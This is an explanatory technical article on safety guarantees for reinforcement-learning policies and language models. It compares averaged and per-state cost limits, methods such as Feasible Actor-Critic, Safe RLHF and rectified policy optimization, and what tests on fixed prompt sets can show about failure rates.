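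Conformal prediction reaches a similar guarantee by ranking. Suppose the owner records the number of hard-braking events on each of 99 trips and sorts the trips by that number. If the next trip comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the probability that it has more events than the 95th trip is at most 5%. The method needs no model of the robot, but the 5% is again an average over starts. The owner can do a separate calculation for each starting location only with enough trips from each one.

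A sampled guarantee also applies only to the policy and the starting distribution that produced the runs. Cloete and colleagues prove how much the failure probability can grow when either changes. If the new policy is never more than α times as likely as the old one to take any action in any state, the failure probability over T steps grows by a factor of at most α^T. With 100 steps and an original bound of 1%, the new bound is 2.7% for α = 1.01 and more than 100% for α = 1.05. A change in the starting distribution multiplies the bound by the density ratio κ, as it does for the average cost.

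### Unknown dynamics and language models

A barrier certificate proves safety only for the engineer's model of the environment. If B is capped at 1 and the model's next-step probabilities are wrong by a total variation distance of up to t, the average of B can be wrong by up to t at each step. Over N steps, this can add up to Nt to the risk, so with t = 0.001, a 200-step guarantee loses 20 percentage points. Measuring the dynamics that accurately in every state is a large task, and trips from the Dock don't provide the data needed for the Yard.

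For a language model that only writes text, the dynamics are known exactly, but the number of states is the obstacle. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and a certificate would have to hold for all these prompts and every continuation. Badings and colleagues verified policies with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, while large language models have billions of parameters.

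Smoothness and monotonicity don't offer an obvious way around this. Deleting the word "not" barely changes a prompt but can reverse its meaning, so no useful Lipschitz constant L holds when distance is measured in words. Prompts also have no natural order in which each is at least as dangerous as the one before. For an agent that uses tools, a proof would also have to account for the unknown dynamics of websites, files and other people.

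Sampled guarantees don't need this structure, so a tester can apply them directly to a language model. If 299 prompts drawn at random from real use all produce safe responses, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of an unsafe response is at most 1%, provided that the judge makes no mistakes and the mix of prompts stays the same. This bound doesn't cover attackers, because they search for prompts that produce unsafe responses instead of drawing them at random.

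## Can a policy be trained to be safe from every starting state?

Training cannot make a policy safe from every starting state, because no policy can meet the limit from an infeasible state. At most, training can make it safe from every feasible state.

Ma and colleagues define the feasible set as every state from which some policy can meet the limit. The set that a particular policy makes feasible contains only the states from which that policy meets the limit, so it always lies inside the feasible set. Suppose that driving as carefully as possible would reduce the robot's expected hard-braking events to 0.5 when it starts on the Ramp and 3 when it starts in the Yard. With a limit of 1, the feasible set is the Dock, the Corridor and the Ramp, but the robot's present policy makes only the Dock and the Corridor feasible. Better training could add the Ramp, but not the Yard, because even the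 most careful driving from there exceeds the limit.

A single policy can be safe from every feasible starting state. Minimising the safety cost alone is an unconstrained problem, so the Bellman equation yields one policy with the lowest possible V(s) in every state. That policy meets the limit wherever any policy does, but it is chosen without regard to the task, and a robot following it may move very slowly everywhere. The practical problem is to earn as much reward as possible while remaining safe from every feasible start.

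### A separate weight for each state

A limit on the average needs only one weight on safety. Feasible Actor-Critic, the 2021 method of Ma and colleagues, gives each state its own weight λ(s), known as a multiplier. If R(s) is the policy's expected total reward from s, training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ β(s) [ R(s) − λ(s)(V(s) − d) ].

It alternates this with an update of the multipliers, which changes each λ(s) in proportion to V(s) − d but keeps it from falling below zero. When training converges, λ(s) is zero wherever V(s) is below d, and positive only where the limit constrains the policy.

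In the Left and Right problem, any multiplier above 1 in Left makes the policy always stay there, while the multiplier in Right can be zero. Safe runs from Right then no longer offset unsafe runs from Left. This lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.4 when 60% of runs start in Left.

At an infeasible state, V(s) − d is positive under every policy, so every update raises the multiplier and it grows without limit. In the Yard, where even careful driving exceeds the limit by 2, a step size of 0.1 would add at least 0.2 per update, or 200 after a thousand updates. Ma and colleagues use this growth to detect infeasible states. Their neural network outputs λ(s) for any state, and they treat values above a threshold as a sign that the state is infeasible. In their experiments they set the threshold to 2, based on the scale of the rewards and costs. A high value can also mean that training has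 not yet found a safe policy.

The method was tested on simulated robots that collect rewards among obstacles, with a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous steps. In 100 test runs on each of two tasks, the final policies exceeded the limit in 3 and 8 runs. Three methods that limit the average share of dangerous steps exceeded 10% in 47 to 77 runs. One of these averaged 9.8%, within the limit, but still exceeded it in 47 runs.

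Ma and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that the best reward under state-wise limits is at least as high as under a limit on the average. If every start is feasible, it cannot be higher, because any policy that is safe from each start is also safe on average. In that case the theorem can hold only if the two rewards are equal, but Left and Right shows that the reward under state-wise limits can be strictly lower.

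Multiplier networks are hard to train. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on augmented Lagrangian multiplier networks, explain that a multiplier always lags behind the policy, so it keeps rising after the policy has become safe and keeps falling after it has become unsafe. Using a network for the multiplier makes this worse, because raising its output at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still needed.

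They make two changes. A penalty on the square of the violation responds at once, while the multiplier catches up. And instead of nudging the network's parameters in the direction of the violation, they calculate the value that each multiplier should have next,

max(0, λ(s) + ρ × violation),

and train the network to output it. The factor ρ grows by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. At that maximum, a state with a multiplier of 0.5 that exceeds its limit by 0.2 gets a new target of 1.5, and one that is 0.2 below its limit gets a target of 0.

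This method had the best overall balance of reward and safety among eight methods tested on eight simulated tasks. In the harder tasks, the others were either unsafe or so cautious that they earned little reward. The convergence proof assumes that the networks are exact and that costs are convex in the policy, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning. It also assumes that a best set of multipliers exists, which is false if a positive share of the starts is infeasible.

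Both methods enforce the limit only at states that training visits, so neither protects the Yard if no training run enters it.

### Tracking the worst future violation

An expected cost adds up harm over a run. A reachability value instead records the worst moment of the run. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is above zero in unsafe states, with larger values for worse violations, and at or below zero in safe ones. The value of a state is the highest h that a run from there will encounter if the policy does its best to keep it low. In a system without randomness, it satisfies

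H(s) = max { h(s), min over actions of H(next state) }.

A state is feasible when H(s) ≤ 0, which corresponds to a cost limit of zero.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for safe robot control, uses the example of a point that moves along a line and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. The point must stay within 1 unit of the centre, so h is its distance from the centre minus 1. If it starts 0.5 from the centre and moves outward at speed 1, it needs 0.5 units to stop and comes to rest exactly at the boundary, so H is 0. If it starts at 0.8 with the same outward speed, it will overshoot the boundary by 0.3, so that start is infeasible even though the point is initially inside the safe region.

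Since a policy cannot try every future, training estimates H from recorded steps. The usual method discounts the future, which can hide distant danger. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. With γ = 0.99, a state with an unavoidable violation 325 or more steps ahead would have a discounted value below zero and look feasible.

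### Local limits built from a safe baseline

Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn one limit at the start of a run into a limit at every state. They need a baseline policy that already meets the limit from the starting state. Its expected cost from each state, plus an allowance for each remaining step, gives a function L(s) that equals d at the start. In every state, the new policy may use only action probabilities for which

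expected cost of this step + average of L after the step ≤ L(s).

Then V(s) ≤ L(s) at every state s, by the argument used for barrier certificates. Training can improve the policy one state at a time, and each new policy is safe when run from the original starting state.

But the local limits are only as strict as the baseline. If the baseline is the robot's present policy and a trip spends an average of five steps in the Corridor, a trip from the Dock lasts six steps on average. The policy has 0.5 events to spare, so each step gets an allowance of about 0.083. The local limit L is then 1 at the Dock, 5.4 on the Ramp and 8.7 in the Yard. A policy that obeys every local limit could still average more than five hard-braking events on trips from the Ramp.

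Chow and colleagues also consider the largest total allowance, which gives the new policy the most freedom. All of it goes to the state that the baseline visits least. On trips from the Dock, that state is the Ramp, where L rises to 10, the same loose bound that a limit at the Dock implies on its own. The baseline never visits the Yard on these trips, so nothing would cap the Yard's allowance. To protect runs that start on the Ramp, the engineer must also require L(Ramp) ≤ 1, which is possible only with a baseline that is already safe there, such as the most careful policy.

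### Adding the budget or the start to the state

A policy can also track how much harm it may still cause if the designer adds the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes (z − c)/γ. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, does this and penalises the policy whenever z is below zero. A robot with one hard-braking event left might take the Ramp quickly, but with none left it would move very slowly.

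This turns a limit on the average into a limit on every run. The policy also receives the same input whether a trip starts on the Ramp with a full budget or arrives there without having braked hard. But the policy has to learn what to do for each combination of place and budget, and training only from the Dock never puts the robot in the Yard with a full budget. Some combinations are also infeasible, such as being on the Ramp with no budget left, if even careful driving sometimes requires hard braking.

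Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add a different record, the highest cost so far. Each step then counts only the amount by which its cost exceeds that record. Costs of 2, 1 and 4 become increases of 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 4. This turns a limit on the worst step into a limit on a sum, which standard methods can handle. Zhao and colleagues limit the mean plus a multiple of the variance, so that most runs stay within the limit. They split the variance into a part within each starting state and a part between starting states, but the guarantee covers the whole mixture of starting states, so it can hold even if harm is certain from a rare one.

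A more direct approach is to give the policy its starting state as an input, which would let it choose correctly at y in Haviv's example. The simplest way to build such a policy is to solve a separate problem for each start, but the amount of training then grows with the number of starts. FARR, one of the methods that So and colleagues test in the work below, trains a new policy for every start it evaluates. At their setting of 50,000 training steps per policy, a thousand starts would need 50 million steps. Training from scratch can also fail on a hard start that a policy could learn to handle after training on easier ones. A single network that receives the start as an input can share what it learns between starts, but it still has to be trained on the hard ones.

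### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of training starts. Its method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, is designed to find a policy that avoids every unsafe state from as many starts as possible. A start here includes conditions that stay fixed during the run, such as the grip of the road, and the policy receives these conditions as input.

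Ordinary training maximises an average over starting states, which gives little weight to rare ones. In one test problem, an agent falls through a map and must steer around obstacles. Of its starts, 90% are easy, 9.99% are infeasible and 0.01% are hard but feasible. For a policy that handles every easy start, solving all the hard ones lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 9.99%. The policy also gets little practice on them, because only one training episode in 10,000 begins from a hard start.

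Harder starts take longer to learn even when all starts are sampled equally often. In an example from So and colleagues, the policy moves through a chain of states, and one wrong action ends the run in failure. A policy that chooses correctly half the time completes a chain of three states, which needs two correct choices, in a quarter of its runs, and a chain of eleven in about one run in a thousand. The estimate of how to improve the policy also becomes noisier as the chain gets longer, so the policy for the longest chain improves most slowly.

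Training on whichever start is currently worst fails if any start is infeasible. If a car starts at high speed in a snowstorm, for example, every policy crashes. All policies then have the same worst case, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Training also keeps using that start, so the policy doesn't learn to drive in good weather either.

So and colleagues therefore search for the feasible starts and train on them at the same time. The systems they study have no randomness, so one safe run proves that a start is feasible, but a failed run doesn't prove that it is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded. Their method repeats four steps.

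1. It runs the current policy from a mixture of starts. In the experiments, 88% were starts that a classifier judged infeasible, 10% were solved starts that had since proved difficult, and 2% came from the original distribution.
2. It updates the policy with a standard algorithm and adds every start that produced a safe run to a list of feasible starts.
3. It retrains the classifier on a blend of that list and the latest runs. An infeasible start never produces a success, so an ideal classifier never accepts one. The list keeps the classifier from rejecting a solved start merely because the current policy fails there.
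4. It picks the listed start where it expects the current policy to do worst and adds it to a store of starts for rehearsal.

The rehearsal store keeps past worst cases as well as the latest one, so the policy does not forget one hard start while learning another. When So and colleagues removed the store, training became unstable and the policy could no longer solve some starts that simpler training could. When they removed the search among apparently infeasible starts, the policy solved far fewer hard ones.

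The experiments compared Feasibility-Guided Exploration with eight other methods on five main tasks, including a car on a two-lane circular track, a hopping robot on two platforms separated by a gap, and an aircraft that must hold its position behind another. The baselines included uniform sampling of starts, an adversary that picks difficult starts, and several that choose starts by how much the policy might learn from them. Feasibility-Guided Exploration covered over 50% more of the challenging starts than the best existing method. In the harder tasks, the other methods trailed it by 40% to 90%. The adversary came second on hard starts in three of the five tasks, but it lost more easy starts than any other method.

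With the hopping robot, the new method eventually used a third of its training runs on the gap, where the robot needs a special manoeuvre to recover, and solved it. A competing method that favoured starting states where its own predictions disagreed did not solve the gap. The new method also had the highest safety rate in two landing tasks with camera images as input, one of which had nine varying conditions.

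Because the true feasible set is unknown in most of these tasks, So and colleagues count a start as feasible if any tested method kept it safe. This leaves out any feasible starts that every method failed on. The new method accounts for nearly all the starts that only one method kept safe, so its coverage score of almost 100% shows that it did better than the others, but not that it kept every feasible start safe.

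The approach also assumes there is no randomness. If the robot sometimes slips, one safe run no longer proves that a start is feasible, and the method would need hundreds of runs from each start to bound the failure rate at 1%. For realistic problems, So and colleagues offer no convergence proof. Their policy performs well from many more starts, but certifying its safety would require a separate proof or test.

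### The price in reward and caution

Training a policy to be safe from every starting state usually lowers its reward somewhat. The table compares Feasible Actor-Critic with a method that limits the average, and FAITH with the same kind of robot controller trained without regard to safety.

| Task | Safe runs | Safe runs, comparison | Share of comparison's reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pressing buttons among obstacles (Feasible Actor-Critic) | 97% | 34% | 83% |
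| Car driving to goals among obstacles (Feasible Actor-Critic) | 92% | 53% | 68% |
| Humanoid walking near a protected area (FAITH) | 99.95% | 80% | 97% |
| Humanoid pushed near a protected area (FAITH) | 85% | 22% | 65% |

Enforcing the safety limit reduces task performance only slightly when the limit rarely conflicts with the task. For example, a walking robot can usually step around a person and carry on. Its performance drops much more when it has to choose between keeping its balance and staying clear of the person.

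A strict limit can also make a policy too cautious. Zhang and colleagues first required that no run ever become unsafe, then relaxed this in their experiments to allow a discounted cost of up to 0.1. With their γ of 0.99, this allows one unsafe step if it comes at least 230 steps into the run.

Methods that separate feasible from infeasible starts rely on a learned estimate of which starts are feasible. If the estimate is too optimistic, the policy pursues reward from a start where harm has become likely, and if it is too pessimistic, the policy gives up on a task it could have done safely. Keswani and colleagues learn the estimate from fixed records, so it is least reliable in situations the records rarely cover. They compensate by choosing actions more conservatively as the estimated danger rises, and report that their policies met the cost limits on every task they evaluated.

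Stricter conditions apply if the robot may not cause harm even while it learns. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a learner that may act only where every outcome possible under its model is safe. A more accurate model enlarges the area where it may act, and data from a larger area improve the model, until neither can improve further. They prove that the area can't grow beyond what the initial model permits unless data from inside it also provide information about the states outside, which requires assuming continuity.

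### What to do from an infeasible start

A policy still has to act when a run begins in an infeasible state. Feasibility-Guided Exploration gives it no guidance there, because the training signal records only whether a run became unsafe. A gentle collision counts the same as a severe one. With state-wise multipliers, the weight on safety grows in these states, which pushes the policy towards the lowest expected cost it can achieve.

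In both FAITH and the work of Keswani and colleagues, the policy maximises reward within the limit from a feasible start and minimises the worst future violation from an infeasible one. The result depends on how the designer measures harm. Keswani and colleagues give every unsafe state the same value of 25, so the worst violation from an infeasible state is 25 whatever the policy does. Only discounting then distinguishes one policy from another, and it favours delaying the violation over making it milder.

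FAITH uses a graded measure of harm, such as how far a robot's limb enters a protected area. One network proposes an action for the task, and another changes it as little as possible to keep the predicted worst harm below zero. If no action can do that, the second network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. In the example of the point on a line, 350 of the 4,096 test starts were infeasible. On these starts, the policy braked immediately and overshot by 0.15 on average, as little as the mathematically best controller. A policy trained with a heavy fixed penalty for harm did equally well on them but got less reward on the feasible starts.

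The humanoid robot learned to fall away from the protected area when a push was too strong for it to stay upright. In cases where every tested controller failed, it entered the area by an average of 0.153 metres, compared with 0.253 metres for the controller without safety training and 0.165 to 0.175 metres for a simpler safety method. The advantage over the simpler method is small, because it is less than the spread between runs. The result also depends on how strongly training penalises predicted harm. In the point-on-a-line example, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from feasible starts from 100% to 0.01%.

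## Does a safety limit averaged over prompts protect each prompt?

A safety limit averaged over prompts does not protect each prompt. A language model can meet the limit while answering some prompts harmfully most of the time, as long as its answers to the others are harmless enough. Researchers have proposed several stricter methods, but most of them strengthen only the guarantee about the average.

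### How the training works

Dai and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which trains two scoring models on human judgements. Raters mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two comparisons can disagree, as when a user asks how to become a serial killer and a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. The reward model is trained on the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model is trained on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety marks, and the marks set its zero point between harmless and harmful responses.

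Training then tries to maximize the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost within the limit, using a single weight λ on cost for all prompts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle more than text, adjusts this shared weight according to a moving average of the cost model's scores.

A further penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage. With that penalty, the best model has an exact formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. The probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

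π₀(y | x) × exp[ (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / α ],

where π₀ is the reference model, r and c are the reward and cost, and α is the strength of the penalty. The mixture of prompts affects every response through λ, although it would not matter without a cost limit, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*.

### Three strengths of limit

A developer can limit the average cost over all prompts, the expected cost of each prompt, or the cost of every response. These limits can lead to different behavior, as a small example shows. Suppose that on risky prompts the model can either comply, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 5, or refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. The reference model does each half the time. On the remaining prompts, every response costs −10. The limit is 0 and α is 1, so the odds of complying with a risky prompt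 are e^(2 − 10λ) to 1. The table shows how often the best model complies.

| Limit applies to | No harmless prompts | 20% harmless prompts | 50% harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Expected cost of each prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every response | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the average limit, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.09 to 0 as the share of harmless prompts grows. A developer who adds everyday questions to the training set, perhaps to make the model more helpful, loosens the limit on dangerous prompts. Developers do change the mix in practice, as Dai and colleagues do in every round of training. The per-prompt limit doesn't depend on the mix, but it still allows harmful answers half the time, because refusals to the same prompt offset them.

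### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues call this offsetting "safety compensation". In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The usual training lowers λ, and the second response's cost could rise to 10 before the average reached the limit. To see whether this matters in practice, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

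Their alternative, rectified policy optimization, replaces the cost c with max(c, 0). Harmless responses then count as zero however harmless they are, so the two prompts average 2.5 instead of −2.5. The average penalty is zero only if every response is within the limit. In each training batch, the method rewards harmless responses for helpfulness alone, and harmful ones for helpfulness minus λ times their cost. The weight λ rises in proportion to the average penalty, up to a maximum, and never falls.

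Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used the cost model to measure average cost and safety, and GPT-4 to measure safety a second way.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
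| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost well below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. The rectified method cut the unsafe share to under 9% without lowering the reward model's helpfulness score. It also reached a much lower average cost, so giving Safe RLHF a stricter average limit might have closed part of the gap. The Alpaca-7B results are a better test because the two methods' average costs are close, and the rectified method still produced fewer than half as many unsafe responses.

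The cost model that graded these responses also guided the training, which probably makes all the methods trained with it look safer than they are. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, but mostly on other prompts, so the difference comes partly from the judge and partly from the prompts. GPT-4 also ranked the rectified method first for both models.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024. Later experiments used models of similar size and also found unsafe responses under an average limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and a limit of −10, which raised the share of responses their cost model classified as safe from 55% to 93%. The share that remains unsafe evidently varies a good deal with the model, the limit and the judge, and none of these experiments shows how large it would be in a current leading model.

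### More certainty about the average

Training estimates the average cost from samples, so the true average can exceed the limit even if the estimate does not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. They first train under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then test the model on prompts held back from training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

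The developer chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning a model whose true average over prompts exceeds the limit. With δ set to 10%, none of 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned an unsafe model. In a single trial at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The guarantee applies to the average cost over the prompt distribution. Suppose the test uses 4,000 prompts and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound at 90% confidence is then about 0.2 above the measured average. If one prompt in a thousand has a cost of 30 instead of −10, the average rises by 0.04, which would barely affect the test result. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. The paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may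 rephrase them to avoid detection.

Its zero point is also less reliable than Safe RLHF's, because it trains the cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores. Adding 20 to the score of every response to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, so a score of 0 need not separate harmless from harmful responses. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a set margin, though they too average the margin over prompts. Any such shift cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

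Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed weight and apply the penalty only when the limit is broken. Their method resembles rectified policy optimization, but it averages the costs before taking the positive part, so in the case of −10 and 5 the penalty is zero. They state that their guarantee does not cover each response, because enforcing the worst case would make training brittle.

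By Pandit and colleagues' theorem, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. This is correct if rewards are never negative. If they can range from −R to R, as the theorem allows, the weight has to be twice as large, because breaking the limit can gain as much as 2R in reward. In their experiments, they use a moderate weight chosen without knowing R, so the theorem does not guarantee that the models they trained stay within ε of the limit.

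### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares whole cost distributions instead of averages. It sorts the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest and counts the new model as safer if, at every rank, its cost is no higher than the reference model's. Unlike with an average, very harmless responses can't make up for a more harmful worst tenth.

But the ranking pools the responses to all prompts. If the reference model's costs are 5 on prompt A and −10 on prompt B, and the new model's are −10 on A and 5 on B, the sorted lists are identical. The new model therefore satisfies the condition, even though its response to B is harmful and the reference model's was harmless.

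Training enforces an even weaker condition. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better, ignores the ranks where it is worse, and requires the total to reach 10. With equal weight on every rank, lowering the cost of the most harmless half by 20 points would satisfy it, even if the worst responses stayed the same. The paper reports that the number of worsened ranks usually falls towards zero late in training. A developer can also put more weight on the worst ranks.

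The benefit seems to come from that weighting. When training counted only the highest-cost responses, 97% of the model's responses were safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. The figure was 92% with equal weights and 88% with nearly all the weight around one rank, though these last two figures varied considerably between repeated runs. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the version with exponentially increasing weights less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%, with the rest tied. The equal-weight version did slightly worse than Safe RLHF.

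### Limits applied while the model writes

Some methods control the choice of response or token without changing the model's parameters. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a small set of calibration prompts to find one weight λ on cost. The search is easy because raising λ never raises the average cost. The system can then generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

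For complete responses, this λ solves the problem in which the safety limit applies to the average over prompts, so it gives no guarantee for any single prompt. When the score guides each token instead, the paper calls the method a heuristic. It also warns that λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in use. In the earlier example, calibrating on an equal mix of risky and harmless prompts gives λ = 0, and the model would then comply with 88% of risky prompts, whatever the mix of prompts in use.

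*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead poses the constrained problem for one given prompt, so low costs on other prompts cannot offset a high cost on that one. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further and aim to limit the cost of every response. They adapt Sauté RL's budget tracking to text and heavily penalize any continuation that exhausts the response's budget. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict which continuations will do well.

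Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version keeps every response within its budget with probability 1. The proof requires that costs are never negative, so that harmless sentences can't restore the budget, and that some policy has a finite expected penalty, which means a safe response must exist for the prompt. The practical version relies on a learned predictor and a limited search, and doesn't have this guarantee. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses were safe, compared with 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already undergone safety training.

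Filters that a developer adds after training also have a limit. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conformal prediction generally cannot give an exact guarantee for each input from finite data. Recent work aims for guarantees between an average over all inputs and a guarantee for each one, such as guarantees for particular topics or groups.

### Errors in the cost model

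A limit on every response is only as reliable as the cost model that scores the responses. Pandit and colleagues point out that when both responses in a comparison are harmless, the cost model must still score one as more harmful. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the paper constructs a case of this size in which the comparisons push a harmless response's score above zero.

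They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. It marked as unsafe a reply telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If even a refusal scores above zero, the prompt may have no response that meets the limit.

Rectified penalties are more sensitive to cost model errors than averages are. Suppose a group of harmless responses should all score −1, but the cost model adds normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The average score is still −1, well within the limit, but about 31% of the responses score above zero and the average rectified penalty is 0.4. Training then pushes the model away from acceptable answers. A harmful response that mistakenly scores below zero incurs no penalty.

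Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons, and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. It scores responses from 0 to 1, which also reduces safety compensation, because a very harmless response can no longer get a large negative score. For example, if the average score is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of responses can score above 0.5, but those responses could all come from the same few prompts.

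### Why a strict limit has no exact weight

If some policy keeps the average cost below the limit, a single best value of λ turns the problem with an average limit into an unconstrained one. Huang and colleagues assume such a policy exists, which lets them calculate λ first and then train the language model only once. Peng and colleagues note that a strict limit is unlikely to meet this condition. The rectified cost can't be negative, so no policy can bring its average below the limit of zero, and there may be no finite weight that enforces the limit exactly.

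With rectified costs, the odds of complying in the risky-prompt example are e^(2 − 5λ) to 1, which is above zero for every finite λ. A moderate weight is enough in practice, since λ = 3.2 brings the probability of complying below one in a million. But the penalty is proportional to the cost, so if complying had a cost of only 0.01 instead of 5, the same result would need a λ of nearly 1,600. A model trained this way can therefore become very unlikely to give seriously harmful responses and still give mildly harmful ones often, especially if λ has a maximum.

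The strict limit also covers only the prompts in the training set, and training uses a small sample of the possible responses to each one.

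## What does an evaluation from a fixed set of prompts or scenarios establish?

An evaluation from a fixed set of prompts or scenarios establishes how often a policy fails, on average, from the starting states in that set. If the tester drew those states at random from real use, the result also gives an upper bound on the average failure rate in use. A set chosen by hand gives no such bound, however large it is.

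Suppose that an evaluation set holds m starting states, s₁ to sₘ, and that a run costs 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. V(s) is then the probability that a run from s fails. A tester who starts equally many runs from each item and reports the share that fail is estimating

[V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(sₘ)] / m,

which is the average cost J(β) when β gives each item a probability of 1/m. More runs from the same items make the estimate more precise, but they add no information about other starts. The figure can differ from the failure rate in use because the set lacks some rare kind of start, or because real starts follow a different distribution. Even if the two averages agree, an average can hide a start from which the policy nearly always fails.

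Some tests also evaluate a slightly different policy from the deployed one. They run a language model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that deployed agents almost never run this way. Deployed agents usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Greedy runs from the same prompt all give the same result, so V(s) is either 0 or 1, and a prompt on which the deployed model fails one time in fifty will usually count as safe.

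### What 299 runs without a failure allow

As with the robot's trips, if a model is run once from each of 299 random starts and never fails, its average failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. But a model that fails 1% of the time from every start has the same 1% average as one that always fails from 1% of starts and never fails from the rest.

| | Fails 1% of the time from every start | Always fails from 1% of starts |
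|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure in 299 starts, one run each | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of no failure in 299 starts, ten runs each | Practically 0 | 5% |
| Expected failures in those 2,990 runs | 30 | 30 |
| Expected number of starts with a failure | 29 | 3 |

With one run per start, these models can't be distinguished however much data is collected, because each new run fails with probability 1% under both. With ten runs per start, the failures are spread over about 29 starts under the first model but concentrated in about three under the second. The difference matters because a few people are certain to be harmed under the second model, whereas everyone bears a small risk under the first.

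A tester can get the same information with fewer runs by running the model once from each of 2,990 different starts, then rerunning it from only the starts that failed. The initial runs should produce about 30 failures with either model. The first model will probably pass all 30 reruns, and the second will fail all of them. This takes about 3,020 runs and reduces the chance of missing the second model's bad starts from 5% to almost zero.

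If no run fails, testing new starts gives a tighter bound than repeating runs from the same starts. Suppose a tester does 299 runs from each of 299 starts, or 89,401 in total. If none fails, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1.05% of starts have a failure probability above 1%. If the tester instead runs once from each of 89,401 different starts and none fails, the average failure rate is at most 0.0034% at the same confidence. At most 0.34% of starts can then have a failure probability above 1%, since a larger share would push the average above 0.0034%. Repeats are useful once something has failed, or when one particular start is especially important, such as the system prompt of a hospital's assistant.

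### Starts too rare to appear in the test

If one use in 10,000 begins from a certain kind of state, a test of 1,000 random starts has about a 90% chance of including no such state, while a million uses will include about a hundred. A tester needs about 30,000 starts for a 95% chance of including at least one, and the model might still pass on that run. If the model fails half the time from such states, a test of 1,000 starts has only about a 5% chance of catching a failure, while a million uses will produce about 50 failures.

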